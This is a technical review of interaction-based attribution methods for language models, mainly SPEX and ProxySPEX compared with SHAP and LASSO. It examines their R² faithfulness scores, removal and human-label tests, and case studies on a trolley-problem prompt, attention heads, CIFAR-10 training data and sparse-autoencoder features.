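| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.72 (3) |
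| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.59 (2) |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.31 | – |

In all 17 groups, SPEX beat every method that assigns one score per feature. Kang and colleagues summarize its advantage on large inputs as "up to 20%". In the ten groups with at least 64 features, its R² exceeded that of the better linear method by 0.04 to 0.24, and by 0.14 on average.

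The smallest of these differences, on DROP passages of 256 to 511 words, could be due to chance, since each group has only about 20 inputs. The results table gives no standard errors. SPEX's scores on DROP rise and fall as the passages get longer (0.58, 0.51, 0.67, 0.48, 0.55), which suggests that the choice of passages affects the scores a good deal.

### How much of the nonlinear part SPEX recovers

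The Banzhaf surrogate is close to the best possible linear surrogate in this experiment. Fitting a linear surrogate to a 1,500-word review requires estimating about 1,500 scores from 43,008 masks, and the estimation error should lower its R² by less than 0.02. The rest of the unexplained variance comes from interactions and noise.

Comparing SPEX with a linear surrogate gives a rough estimate of how much of the interaction effects SPEX found. In reviews of 64 to 127 words, the linear surrogate leaves 34% of the variance unexplained, and SPEX recovers 21 of those 34 percentage points. It recovers 12 of 41 points in the longest reviews, 10 of 47 in the longest HotpotQA inputs, and only 4 of 56 in DROP passages of 256 to 511 words. SPEX captured at least this much of the interaction effects, and possibly more, because it may have missed some linear effects. For the longest reviews it kept an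 average of 82 coefficients, fewer than the number of words, so it can't have included an effect for every word.

Interactions matter in all three tasks, but SPEX misses most of the nonlinear part of the model's output on long inputs. On question answering with at least 64 features, it leaves between a third and just over half of the total variance unexplained. For a 400-word DROP passage, the SPEX explanation predicts about half of the variation in the output, and single-word scores predict almost as much.

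### Listing methods on short inputs

In the seven groups where Kang and colleagues could run a Faith-Banzhaf surrogate of order two or more, SPEX scored higher in three, lower in three and tied in one, with differences of at most 0.05. They write in a caption that SPEX uniformly outperforms all baselines on the film reviews, but the third-order surrogate scored slightly higher on reviews of 16 to 31 words. In the text, they more accurately describe SPEX as competitive with the best interaction indices.

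On inputs of up to 14 features, where running every mask takes fewer model calls than SPEX, a full transform would score 1.00 apart from noise. SPEX averaged 0.87 on HotpotQA inputs of 8 to 15 sentences. The test is also easier at these lengths because there are few possible masks. An input of 11 sentences has only 2,048, so the 10,000 test masks include many repeats, and most of them also appeared in training.

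The main advantage of SPEX over the listing methods is its running time. Kang and colleagues found that the other interaction methods' running times on the film reviews rose steeply with length, while SPEX's did not increase. For a 1,500-word review, a second-order regression has about 1.1 million columns, so with 43,008 masks its table would have 48 billion entries.

The case for SPEX over second-order methods is much less clear at around 100 features. An input of 127 sentences has 8,128 single features and pairs, and SPEX's budget at that length is 31,488 masks. A server can run an ordinary regression of this size, but the comparison has no second-order results above 63 features. On inputs of 32 to 63 sentences, a second-order surrogate scored 0.59 and SPEX scored 0.57, so a second-order surrogate might also have matched SPEX's 0.63 on the longest HotpotQA inputs.

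The table also leaves out LASSO over low-order parity functions, which is probably the best listing method. Kang and colleagues' code includes a faster solver for it, approximate message passing, which passes estimates back and forth between the outputs and the coefficients. Reporting LASSO's R² would have shown how much SPEX loses, if anything, by searching for interactions instead of listing them.

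### Why SHAP scores below zero

Predicting worse than a constant seems a strange result for the most popular attribution method, but the two-word example gives the same result with exact Shapley values. Each word's value is +0.5. Starting from f(none) = 0 and adding the values of the visible words gives these predictions:

| Words visible | Output | Shapley values added to f(none) | Best linear surrogate |
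|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | −0.75 |
| word 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| word 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| R² | | −0.64 | 0.18 |

Both surrogates add 0.5 for each visible word and differ only in the constant, which is 0 for the Shapley surrogate and −0.75 for the best linear one. The Shapley surrogate is exact for the empty and full inputs but wrong by 1.5 for the two masks that show one word. The best linear surrogate is wrong by 0.75 on all four masks, which gives a smaller total squared error.

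With more features, the scores can differ too. For any surrogate that adds a score φᵢ for each visible feature to a constant c, the Fourier transform splits the loss into two parts:

$$R^2 = R^2_{\text{linear}} - \frac{\big(c + \tfrac12 \sum_i \varphi_i - \bar f\,\big)^2 + \tfrac14 \sum_i (\varphi_i - \beta_i)^2}{\text{variance of } f}$$

Here R²_linear is the R² of the best linear surrogate, and βᵢ is the Banzhaf value of feature i. The first part of the loss comes from predicting the wrong average, and the second from using scores other than the Banzhaf values. Shapley values add up to f(all) − f(none), so when c is f(none), the average prediction is halfway between f(none) and f(all). In the example, this midpoint is 0.5 and the true average is −0.25. The squared difference is 82% of the variance, so R² falls from 0.18 to −0.64.

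The same mechanism can produce very large drops in R² on long texts, because their outputs vary little across random masks. Suppose all 1,500 words of a review contribute about equally. Nearly every mask keeps close to half of them, and the standard deviation of the output is only about 1.3% of the difference between the outputs for the empty and full review. If a review with half its words visible produces 55.5% of that difference instead of 50%, the midpoint is more than four standard deviations from the average output. R² falls by about 18, which is roughly the gap between SHAP and the Banzhaf surrogate on the longest reviews. The same 5.5-point deviation would lower R² by only about 1.2 on a 100-word review.

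This explanation for the reported scores is plausible, but it depends on the constant used with the SHAP values, which Kang and colleagues don't state. The usual choice is f(none), since Shapley values measure changes from the empty input. If they fitted the constant to random masks instead, the negative scores must come from the individual SHAP values, which could differ from the Banzhaf values or be poorly estimated. KernelSHAP, the estimator they used, gives most weight to masks that hide very few or nearly all of the features, while the test masks hide about half. Anyone with the recorded outputs could refit the constant and see how much of the loss disappears, without running the model again.

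Kang and colleagues observe that SHAP gets worse as n grows. This is broadly true for the film reviews, though the score rose from −6.77 to −4.78 between two of the longer groups. On DROP, the scores in order of length were −0.07, 0.02, 0.14, −5.29 and −0.23, with no clear trend. Average R² can be misleading because R² has no lower limit, so one very low score can dominate. For example, one review with an R² of −346 and 19 reviews at zero would average −17.3. The median would be more informative.

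### Whether R² is a fair test of Shapley values

Unlike linear surrogates, Shapley values are meant to divide the difference between the model's outputs on the full and empty inputs among the features, under stated axioms. These axioms don't require the scores to predict the output when half the features are missing. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this and call the low faithfulness scores unsurprising. The Banzhaf values and the Faith-Banzhaf index, by contrast, minimize the average squared error over all masks, which is what R² measures, so no surrogate of the same order can have a higher R² than one that uses their exact values.

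The ranking also depends on how the test draws its masks. Suppose an answer requires five documents, so the output is 1 when all five are visible and 0 otherwise. The table compares three additive surrogates. The second column of numbers uses masks in which each number of visible documents, from zero to five, is equally likely.

| Surrogate | R², all masks equally likely | R², all sizes equally likely | Prediction for the full input |
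|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear fit to all masks | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Shapley values, constant fitted to all masks | −0.62 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Shapley values, constant f(none) | −7.88 | −0.44 | 1 |

The true output on the full input, which is the one the user asked about, is 1. Only the surrogate with the worst R² predicts this value, while the best linear fit predicts 0.19. But when all sizes are equally likely, the Shapley values with a fitted constant score higher than the linear fit. No additive surrogate describes this function well under either test, because the output depends entirely on a five-way interaction.

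The argument for R² is that people use attribution scores to guess what would happen if something were removed. Shapley values can predict this poorly even near the full input. Removing any one of the five documents lowers the output by 1, but each has a Shapley value of only 0.2. The best linear fit is further off, giving each document a score of 0.06. A surrogate that includes the five-way interaction predicts the output correctly for every mask, and therefore for any removal.

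R² also measures the error in a Fourier surrogate's coefficients, as Butler and colleagues point out. By Parseval's identity, SPEX's average R² of 0.71 on the longest reviews means that the squared errors of all its coefficients add up to 29% of the variance. The requirement that Shapley values sum to the correct total provides no such check, because the values can meet it and still predict poorly.

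A rank correlation is a fairer test when the question is which features matter most. The *linear datamodeling score*, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues use, is the rank correlation, across random masks, between the model's actual outputs and the summed scores of the visible features. Adding a constant to every prediction, or multiplying all the scores by the same positive number, doesn't change it. In the two-word example, the Shapley values and the best linear surrogate both get 0.33, although their R² values are −0.64 and 0.18. Their scores are also equal with the five documents.

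The very low SHAP scores are therefore good evidence that adding up SHAP values predicts the output on randomly masked text poorly, but they are not evidence that SHAP ranks the words badly.

### Shapley-type interactions have the same problem

Adding interactions doesn't remove the conflict between these aims. In the earlier example with three required documents, the second-order Faith-Banzhaf surrogate has an R² of 0.86, Faith-Shapley 0.81 and Shapley-Taylor 0.62. All three are exactly correct by their own definitions, but only Faith-Banzhaf gives all masks equal weight, as R² does.

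The differences were much larger in the SPEX experiments. On HotpotQA inputs of 8 to 15 sentences, these were the average R² values:

| Order | Faith-Banzhaf | Faith-Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | −19.14 |
| 3 | 0.77 | −2.33 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The two indices use the same kinds of terms at each order, so a lack of interactions can't explain the gap. Faith-Shapley has to match the output exactly on the full and the empty context. Without any context, the model may well assign the original answer an extremely low probability. A surrogate that must match that value with no interactions above pairs can be far off when only part of the context is kept. On the film reviews of the same length, where the classifier's output probably changes more gradually, Faith-Shapley scored 0.93, 0.98 and 1.00.

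Shapley-Taylor had the most extreme faithfulness score in the comparison, −710.85 at third order on reviews of 16 to 31 words. At second order, it scored 0.46 on the same reviews. Estimation error most likely caused the drop. A review of 31 words has 4,495 triples, and the prediction for a mask that shows 15 words is a sum that includes the estimates for 455 of them. Small errors with the same sign would be enough to make that sum very inaccurate.

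This also limits what we can learn about ProxySHAP from R². Thies and colleagues mainly measure how close an estimate comes to the true Shapley or Banzhaf interaction, and ProxySHAP does well by that standard. But even exact Shapley interactions can have a poor R², so success on one measure doesn't imply success on the other.

### LASSO as the linear baseline

A method that models interactions should be compared with the best method that doesn't. LASSO suits this comparison better than SHAP because it fits its own constant and, apart from its penalty, minimizes squared error on uniformly random masks. If a surrogate with interactions still predicts better than LASSO, the gap can't be due to a wrong constant or a different weighting of the masks.

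LASSO also needs few masks when only a few features matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B summarize news articles and answer questions from the Natural Questions dataset. They counted a sentence in the context as relevant to a statement by the model if excluding it changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. Statements usually had few relevant sentences, even when the context was long, so LASSO gave accurate predictions from a small number of masks.

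Their results suggest that linear explanations don't always fail. However, they fit the log-odds of the response, whereas Kang and colleagues fit its average log-probability per token. A linear surrogate may work well on one scale and badly on the other, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

At SPEX's main budget, replacing ridge regression with LASSO would probably change little, since there are enough masks to estimate every score. The choice matters more at small budgets. With b = 4, SPEX uses 2,688 masks for the longest reviews, or fewer than two per word. Ridge regression has to estimate a score for every word from these masks, while LASSO can set most scores to zero. This may be one reason for the conflicting results at small budgets, where SPEX often beat the linear models of Kang and colleagues but not the LASSO of Butler and colleagues. Kang and colleagues did include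 LIME, which uses LASSO, but LIME weights the masks unequally and so uses them less efficiently for this test.

### ProxySPEX at equal budgets

Butler and colleagues gave LASSO, SPEX and ProxySPEX the same budget of αn log₂ n masks, with α from 2 to 8, and measured R² on 1,000 test masks per input. They used 20 film reviews and 50 inputs from each of three other datasets.

| Task | Features per input |
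|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256–512 words |
| HotpotQA | 64–128 sentences |
| DROP | 256–512 words |
| MS-COCO, photographs with captions | 60–85 image patches and words |

The ProxySPEX paper reports that its method was about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO on average across the datasets. It was already ahead with few masks, and its lead grew as the number of masks increased.

LASSO stopped improving early, as expected. A HotpotQA input of 96 sentences gets 1,264 masks at α = 2, or about 13 for each sentence's score. With that many masks, a linear surrogate is close to its best possible fit, and more masks can't help it represent interactions. ProxySPEX can use the extra masks to fit more complicated trees.

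SPEX has the opposite problem at these budgets. With its usual settings, an input of 96 sentences allows only b = 3 at α = 2 and b = 5 at α = 8, so SPEX sorts all the coefficients into 8 or 32 groups per matrix. By the earlier rule of thumb, a coefficient at b = 3 must account for about half of the unexplained variance to stand out from the others in its group. A 384-word review allows b = 7 at α = 8, which gives SPEX 128 groups and a much better chance of detecting individual coefficients.

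The ranking of SPEX and LASSO therefore depends on the budget. LASSO is better with a few thousand masks, while SPEX explained more than any linear method when it had tens of thousands. The results don't show which is better at budgets between those in the two papers. ProxySPEX avoids most of this trade-off on the tasks Butler and colleagues tried, but all their tests used inputs of at most 512 features.

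Butler and colleagues' LASSO baseline had no interaction terms, so it shows that ProxySPEX gains from modeling interactions, but not that trees are needed to find them. They dismissed methods that list every candidate interaction as infeasible, but listing all pairs is feasible for the HotpotQA and image inputs. An input of 96 sentences has 4,656 single features and pairs, which LASSO can handle even with the budget of about 5,000 masks at α = 8. On CLIP, Thies and colleagues found that a second-order regression did worse than their trees, which supports using trees on image–caption pairs but leaves the question open for text.

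The ProxySPEX paper also gives conflicting accounts of which language model produced its question-answering results. The main text lists Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for HotpotQA and Llama-3-8B-Instruct for DROP, but the appendix lists Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 8-bit weights for HotpotQA and the same model for DROP. If the appendix is right, these results come from the same small model as the SPEX experiments and don't show that the method's advantage extends to a larger one.

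### Comparing R² across papers

Some published R² values look better than others because their denominators differ. In their 2024 paper, Kang and colleagues do not subtract the mean output in the denominator. This makes no difference when the mean is zero, but in the two-word example it raises the best linear surrogate's score from 0.18 to 0.25, the Shapley surrogate's from −0.64 to −0.50, and the score of a constant equal to the mean output from 0 to 0.08.

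The change can be much larger when the average output is far from zero. If the average is three standard deviations from zero, a constant surrogate scores 0.90, and a surrogate with an ordinary R² of −17.31 scores −0.83.

The choice of R² formula can affect which of two surrogates has the higher average over many inputs, because it changes how much each input counts. It can't change their order on a single input, where both scores have the same denominator. The best way to compare papers is to recalculate R² from the recorded outputs with the mean subtracted. The value function, masking method and input length also need to match.

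### Independent tests and larger models

The SPEX and ProxySPEX papers come from largely the same researchers at Berkeley. Thies and colleagues, a separate group, tested ProxySPEX on 200 image–caption pairs. Their test is the closest of these experiments to an independent one, but they did not repeat the comparison of SPEX with linear methods on long texts.

The language models in all these R² comparisons are small, with at most 8 billion parameters even if the main text of the ProxySPEX paper is right. Kang and colleagues also applied SPEX to the closed model GPT-4o mini and to LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, which answers questions about images, but they reported no R² for these case studies. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the much larger models that people now use. A larger model might combine evidence from more documents, which would make interactions more important. It might also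 be able to recover an answer from any one of several passages, in which case removing a single passage would be less informative and the interactions would be of a different kind.

Someone who wants to explain a larger model can run this comparison by fitting LASSO with single features, LASSO with pairs and boosted trees to the model's outputs on the same masks. A few thousand uniformly random masks are enough. If neither LASSO with pairs nor boosted trees predicts the outputs on a separate sample of masks better than single-feature LASSO, the single-feature explanation is preferable for that input because it is shorter.

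## Testing and using the interactions found

A high R² means a surrogate predicts the output well on average over random masks. Most readers, however, look only at the five or ten largest interactions and draw conclusions about the model's answer to the full text. R² can be high even if those interactions are wrong, or correct but easy to misread. Researchers have therefore also tested explanations by hiding the highest-ranked features, comparing the explanations with human judgments, and editing the prompt.

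### Removing the most influential features

In a removal test, the surrogate chooses r features to hide, and the experimenter runs the model to see how much the output really changes. Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues both divide the change by the size of the original output:

$$\text{Rem}(r) = \frac{|f(\text{all}) - f(S^*)|}{|f(\text{all})|}, \qquad S^* = \underset{|S| = n-r}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \big|\hat f(\text{all}) - \hat f(S)\big|$$

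When r is small, this test complements R² because hiding 5 of 100 features changes a text much less than a random mask does.

When each feature has one score, choosing what to hide only requires sorting the scores, but interactions make the choice harder. Suppose document A or document B is enough to raise the output by 1, and document C adds 0.6 regardless of the others. The Banzhaf values are 0.6 for C and 0.5 each for A and B. If r = 2, using a linear surrogate leads to hiding C and either A or B, which lowers the output by 0.6. Hiding A and B would lower it by 1, and a surrogate with a coefficient of −1 on that pair can be used to find this choice.

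In a long text, there are too many sets of r features to try them all, even on a surrogate. Butler and colleagues convert the surrogate to Möbius form and solve an integer program, an optimization problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Each set R with a nonzero coefficient, along with each of its subsets, gets a variable y_R, which is 1 if all the features in R are visible and 0 otherwise. The program is

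$$\max \sum_R \hat M(R)\, y_R \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_R \le y_Q \ \text{for } Q \subset R, \qquad \sum_{i \in R} y_{\{i\}} \le |R| - 1 + y_R, \qquad \sum_i y_{\{i\}} = n - r$$

The first constraint stops a set from counting as visible when one of its subsets is not. The second forces y_R to be 1 when every feature in R is visible, so the solution can't leave out a negative term that applies. The third fixes the number of features kept. Solving the program once for the highest output and once for the lowest gives the largest change in either direction. A surrogate with 200 Fourier coefficients on sets of up to five features needs at most 6,400 y variables. Butler and colleagues report that solving the program takes negligible time compared with running the language model and fitting the trees.

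On inputs of 32 to 63 features, SPEX did about as well as second-order methods on the film reviews and better than every other method on HotpotQA and DROP. On longer inputs, it beat all the methods that give one score per feature. A second-order surrogate had a slightly higher R² than SPEX on HotpotQA inputs of 32 to 63 features, so the two tests can rank methods differently.

Butler and colleagues ran the test with 8n log₂ n masks per input. The features that ProxySPEX chose changed the output over 20% more than those chosen by marginal methods. SPEX beat LASSO only on the film reviews, because it had too few masks for the other tasks. As in their R² comparison, a caveat is that LASSO had no terms for pairs.

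In the question-answering tasks, confident answers can dominate the average of Rem(r) over inputs because of its denominator. There, f(all) is the average log-probability of the model's own answer, which is close to zero when the model is confident. If masking lowers it from −0.05 to −2.05, the score is 40, while the same fall from −1 to −3 gives a score of only 2. Reporting the change without dividing it would avoid this problem.

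The test also provides little evidence about the interactions themselves. A surrogate can identify the right features but get their interactions wrong, for example by giving each of two documents a large separate effect when only their combination affects the output. The test also hides features with the same placeholder as the training masks, so it can't show whether the placeholder created an interaction.

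### Agreement with human labels

HotpotQA's human annotators marked the sentences that a reader needs in order to answer each question. Kang and colleagues used these labels to check SPEX. They took the r most important interactions in an explanation, calculated what fraction of the sentences in each one had a label, and averaged the fractions:

$$\text{Recovery@}r = \frac{1}{r} \sum_{i=1}^{r} \frac{|L \cap T_i|}{|T_i|}$$

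L is the set of labelled sentences and T_i is the set of sentences in the i-th interaction. The test used r = 10 and compared SPEX with Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shapley, both third-order because no question needed more than three sentences. SPEX had the highest recovery at every number of masks tested. It came close to its best result with few masks, while the other two methods needed many more.

They also give an example with 128 sentences, in which the answer depends on three. SPEX ranked the set of those three as the most important third-order interaction. This shows that the search can find a specific triple among 341,376 candidates, but they don't report how often it does.

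The recovery score does not measure whether an explanation correctly describes how the sentences combine. An explanation that lists the three labelled sentences separately, with no interactions, has a perfect Recovery@3. A model that needs all three sentences can also get the same score as a model for which any one is enough. In both cases, every non-empty subset of the three has a Fourier coefficient of size 1/8, so ranking the interactions by size gives seven sets that contain only labelled sentences. With r = 10, the score can't reach 1 because there are only seven such sets, and the best possible score for a third-order index is 0.9.

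Agreement with human labels also doesn't prove that an explanation shows what the model used. The labels mark the sentences a person needs, but a language model may have learned the answer during training or guessed it from one sentence, in which case a correct explanation would score badly. A simple program that picked sentences by how many unusual words they share with the question might score well without running the model. To check directly which sentences the model used, one can run it on all eight combinations of the three labelled sentences, keeping the rest of the text visible. If the model needs all three, the probability of its answer should fall sharply whenever any of them is missing.

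### A tiered evaluation

*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) proposes TRUST, a framework with five tiers of evidence for judging interpretability methods. It applies TRUST to SPEX, considering only SPEX's use on HotpotQA.

| Tier | What a method must show | Grade for SPEX |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model predicts well, and the explanation is accurate and relevant to its users | Partial |
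| 2 | Independent experts can check the output, at a realistic cost in time | Partial |
| 3 | The output is stable and means the same thing to everyone who uses it | Unaddressed |
| 4 | The method works across many datasets, including some with known answers | Partial |
| 5 | Acting on the output leads to results that new experiments confirm | Unaddressed |

Sanchez and Yu judge SPEX more harshly on tier 4 in their text than in their table. They describe it as highly transferable in principle, but point out that researchers have tested it on only a handful of datasets. They conclude that it falls short on tiers 4 and 5 because it can help detect faulty reasoning but doesn't supply actions or testable hypotheses for improving it. Yu co-authored the SPEX and ProxySPEX papers and the work on iterative random forests, the method with the best grades overall. Sanchez and Yu describe the shorter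 case studies, including the one on SPEX, as brief demonstrations rather than exhaustive evaluations.

Their main objection is that the human annotators provided a "flat set of words", which may not be compatible with SPEX's Boolean interactions. According to the SPEX paper, the labels mark sentences, not words. A flat list can also be compatible with a Boolean interaction. If a person needs all the listed sentences, the list describes an AND, which SPEX can report after conversion to Möbius form. A flat list is inadequate when the text states a fact twice, because it can't express that either sentence would be enough.

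The objection still applies to the test, because the recovery score treats both the labels and the interactions as sets of sentences. It therefore ignores the difference between AND and OR, which an interaction is supposed to reveal. Better labels wouldn't fix this without a new score. That score could compare the surrogate's predictions for each combination of labelled sentences with what the labels imply.

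The third tier suggests a test that doesn't require running the language model again. Iterative random forests resample the data many times and keep only the interactions that reappear. An analyst can do the same with ProxySPEX by drawing new samples from the recorded masks, refitting the trees and counting how often each interaction appears. An interaction that appears in only half of the refits is too unstable to include in an explanation.

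Sanchez and Yu's account of iterative random forests also describes stronger evidence, from a study of an inherited heart disease. The researchers mixed the method's top-ranked gene interactions with middle-ranked and random ones, and biologists reviewed them without knowing which were the top results. Laboratory experiments then confirmed four of five proposed effects. The same blinded review would work for language models, and experiments are much easier because anyone can edit a prompt.

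### Reading positive and negative terms

A *synergy* is a joint effect stronger than the separate effects would suggest, and a *redundancy* is a weaker one. Telling them apart requires converting the surrogate to Möbius form first, because the meaning of a Fourier coefficient's sign changes with the order of the interaction. Even then, the sign of the Möbius coefficient is not enough to distinguish them, as these invented outputs show. In each row, the output is 0 when both features are hidden.

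| Features | First alone | Second alone | Both | Coefficient of the pair | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb", "excellent" | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | −0.8 | Redundancy |
| "awful", "terrible" | −1 | −1 | −1.2 | 0.8 | Redundancy |
| Two halves of a proof | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | Synergy |
| "never", "fails" | −1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | Reversal |

The second and third rows have the same coefficient but opposite meanings. A positive term between two features is a synergy if each feature raises the output, but if each lowers it, the term may only mean that the second feature adds little to the effect of the first.

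The coefficients of larger sets are harder to interpret because they also correct for the coefficients of their subsets. If any one of three documents is enough for the answer, each document has a coefficient of 1, each pair has −1, and the triple has +1. The triple's coefficient is positive because the three pairs together subtract too much, so it isn't evidence of synergy. Checking the surrogate's predictions for all eight combinations of documents is safer than relying on the signs.

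These coefficients also describe the joint effect of a set of inputs when everything else is hidden. To get the joint effect of a pair with everything else visible, add the pair's own coefficient to those of all the larger sets that contain it. In the three-document example, this gives −1 + 1 = 0, because the third document already contains the answer and hiding either or both of the others makes no difference.

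Kang and colleagues asked LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B what the photograph of a dog with a basketball showed, and measured the log-probability of its answer, "A dog playing with a basketball." SHAP marked the patches with the dog and the ball as important. SPEX also found positive interactions between the dog and the ball and negative ones between different parts of the dog. The negative interactions probably reflect redundancy, since one part of a dog is often enough to recognize it.

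Kang and colleagues take the positive terms as a sign that the model understands the relation between the two objects. The log scale makes this more plausible, because if the dog patches affected only the word "dog" and the ball patches only the word "basketball", their effects on the log-probability would add and there would be no interaction. But the interaction could also arise because the ball helps the model recognize a blurred dog, or because the model has learned that dogs in photographs often play with balls. Computing the interaction separately for each word of the answer would show whether it comes from "playing with" or from the names of the objects. This needs no new model runs if the experimenter has saved each token's log-probability.

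### The altered trolley problem

In the usual trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and pulling a lever would divert it. Kang and colleagues used a version in which the trolley is heading away from the people. In this version, pulling the lever may also cause physical strain because "you haven't yet stretched", and GPT-4o mini had to answer whether it is true or false that you should not pull the lever. The correct answer is "True", but the model answered "False" 92.1% of the time.

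In the SHAP scores, the two uses of "trolley" were the most negative, and the last sentence, about stretching, appeared to help the model. SPEX found a negative fourth-order interaction among "pulling", "lever" and the two uses of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original puzzle, so that these words together lead it to the familiar answer.

Masking alone can't establish this, because users wouldn't write a text full of placeholders. An edit test replaces the words while keeping the text fluent and the correct answer the same. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of such a test. Replacing "trolley" with synonyms such as "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to almost zero.

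This is good evidence that the four words matter, and it is more useful than a high R² because it shows how to correct the error. But the comparison with SHAP isn't quite fair, since one edit changed two words and the other changed four. A fairer test would also replace the four words that have the most negative SHAP scores and, separately, four words chosen at random. The post doesn't give exact failure rates for the edited prompts or the number of synonym sets the researchers tried.

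The result also doesn't fit a simple AND of the four words. If the error needed all four together, replacing "trolley" alone should have removed it. If any one of the words were enough to cause the error, only replacing all four would help, which matches the edits. But that effect would have a positive fourth-order coefficient, and SPEX found a negative one. The most likely explanation is that replacing a word with a synonym has a different effect from replacing it with a placeholder. "Tram" probably still triggers the model's association with the puzzle, while a placeholder doesn't.

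Replacing or keeping each of the four words gives 16 versions of the prompt. Running all of them would show how the edits combine, and the analyst could compute the interactions between edits with the same formulas as for masks. Another useful test would be to run GPT-4o mini without the last sentence. Based on SHAP, this should make the answer worse. But it would also remove the harmful four-way interaction, because that sentence contains the only use of "pulling".

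Kang and colleagues did try this deletion with another model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which answered correctly in only 11.8% of 1,000 runs. In this model, SPEX gave negative scores to many individual words in the last sentence and found a large third-order interaction among "you haven't yet". Deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%. If they used 1,000 runs again, the difference is more than five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The model was still wrong nearly four times out of five, so the sentence explains only a small part of the error. The two models made the same mistake, but different words contributed to it, so an explanation of one model's error may not apply to another's.

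### Attention heads

The same methods work on anything an experimenter can switch on and off. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to attention heads, the parallel units in each layer of a language model that pass information between tokens. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each. They studied three layers at a time, near the start, middle and end of the model, so each experiment had 96 features. They hid a head by setting its output to zero. The value function was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history from the MMLU benchmark.

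For each group of layers, the researchers measured accuracy with 5,000 random selections of heads, which took about two and a half hours on one H100 graphics processor. They then used the integer program to choose which heads to keep for the highest predicted accuracy. They used the subject's other 111 questions to test ProxySPEX against LASSO and the best of 5,000 random selections of the same size.

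ProxySPEX had the highest test accuracy in all three groups of layers and at every number of heads tested. According to the 2026 post, pruning could even improve the model's performance on the task. The consistent ranking is encouraging, but an accuracy of 70% on 111 questions has a standard error of more than four percentage points, so a small gain over the unpruned model could easily be due to chance. The experiment also covers only one model and one school subject, US history, and other subjects, such as algebra, may depend on different heads.

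In the surrogates, individual heads accounted for most of the variance in the early layers. Interactions became more important in later layers, particularly between heads in the same layer. The number of pairs doesn't explain the importance of same-layer interactions, since only 1,488 of the 4,560 possible pairs are within a layer.

The method of hiding heads may explain part of this pattern. Butler and colleagues set the hidden heads to zero, then scaled up the layer's output to compensate, doubling it if half the heads were hidden. Each head's effect therefore depends on how many others in its layer are visible, which can create interactions within a layer that the normal model doesn't have. The scaling can't be the whole explanation, because they also applied it in early layers, where interactions were weak. Repeating the experiment without scaling would show how much of the pattern remains.

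### Training images

Butler and colleagues also used ProxySPEX to study which training examples led to a prediction. Here each mask selects part of the training set, and testing a mask means training a new model on that part. This would normally take far too much compute, but they reused 300,000 existing training runs on CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The value function was the classifier's score for the correct class of a test image minus its highest score for any other class. They analyzed 60 test images, six from each class.

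They converted the results to Möbius form and looked for synergies and redundancies. Training images with the same label as the test image usually raise its score, so a positive term among them counts as a synergy. They reversed the rule for sets that include an image with another label. The redundant sets mostly contained near-duplicates, such as several dogs whose outlines resembled a test image of a horse. The synergistic sets often combined different classes. In one case, a sports car and two trucks each resembled a different aspect of a test image of a car.

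Butler and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of synergy is a heuristic. For one test image of a frog, it selected bird images that were redundant, because strong higher-order interactions affected the result. This is the same problem as with the three documents.

Möbius coefficients are particularly ill-suited to this experiment. A pair's coefficient describes a classifier trained on those two images alone, but every classifier in the data was trained on about 25,000. The Banzhaf interaction index suits the experiment better because it averages the pair's joint effect over random halves of the training set, like those used in the experiment. It also depends on only one Fourier coefficient, so higher-order interactions can't distort it.

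The images themselves are weak evidence, because people easily find similarities between pictures they have been told belong together. There are about 1.25 billion possible pairs for each test image, so the strongest one might be a chance result. A simple check would be to find the pairs using half of the 300,000 training runs and measure their effects in the other half. A more direct test would be to retrain the classifier without a proposed pair, and without each of its images separately, but this would need many repetitions because the effect of two images in 50,000 is small.

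### Features inside a language model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite a language model's internal activations as a sum of a few features, many of which people can interpret. Researchers often study these features one at a time. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested whether the combined effect of several features equals the sum of their separate effects. For each prompt, they chose the 16 most active features at one layer and token position, removed random subsets of them and measured how the model's behavior changed.

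Their measure, the SAE Additivity Residual, is the share of the variance left after fitting every interaction up to a chosen order. When each feature has a 50% chance of being kept, this equals the share of the variance in Fourier coefficients above that order. At order one, it is 1 minus the R² of the best linear surrogate. They didn't need a sparse transform because 16 features have only 136 single effects and pairs. They fitted these effects by regression on 256 subsets and tested the fit on 128 others.

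The tests used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and six simple behaviors, such as making verbs agree with their subjects. Adding pairs improved the predicted ranking of subsets in all 18 combinations of model and behavior, but the average rank correlation rose only from 0.978 to 0.996. For many of these tasks, individual effects were nearly enough to predict the ranking. Pairs made a much larger difference in an experiment that combined features to steer a model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. There, the rank correlation rose from 0.587 to 0.779.

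The interactions in the first experiment may have been small partly because the changes were small. Removing 16 features at one position disturbs the model much less than hiding half the words in a prompt, and most smooth functions are nearly linear over short distances. When Ma and colleagues halved the size of the contributions they removed, the unexplained variance fell further.

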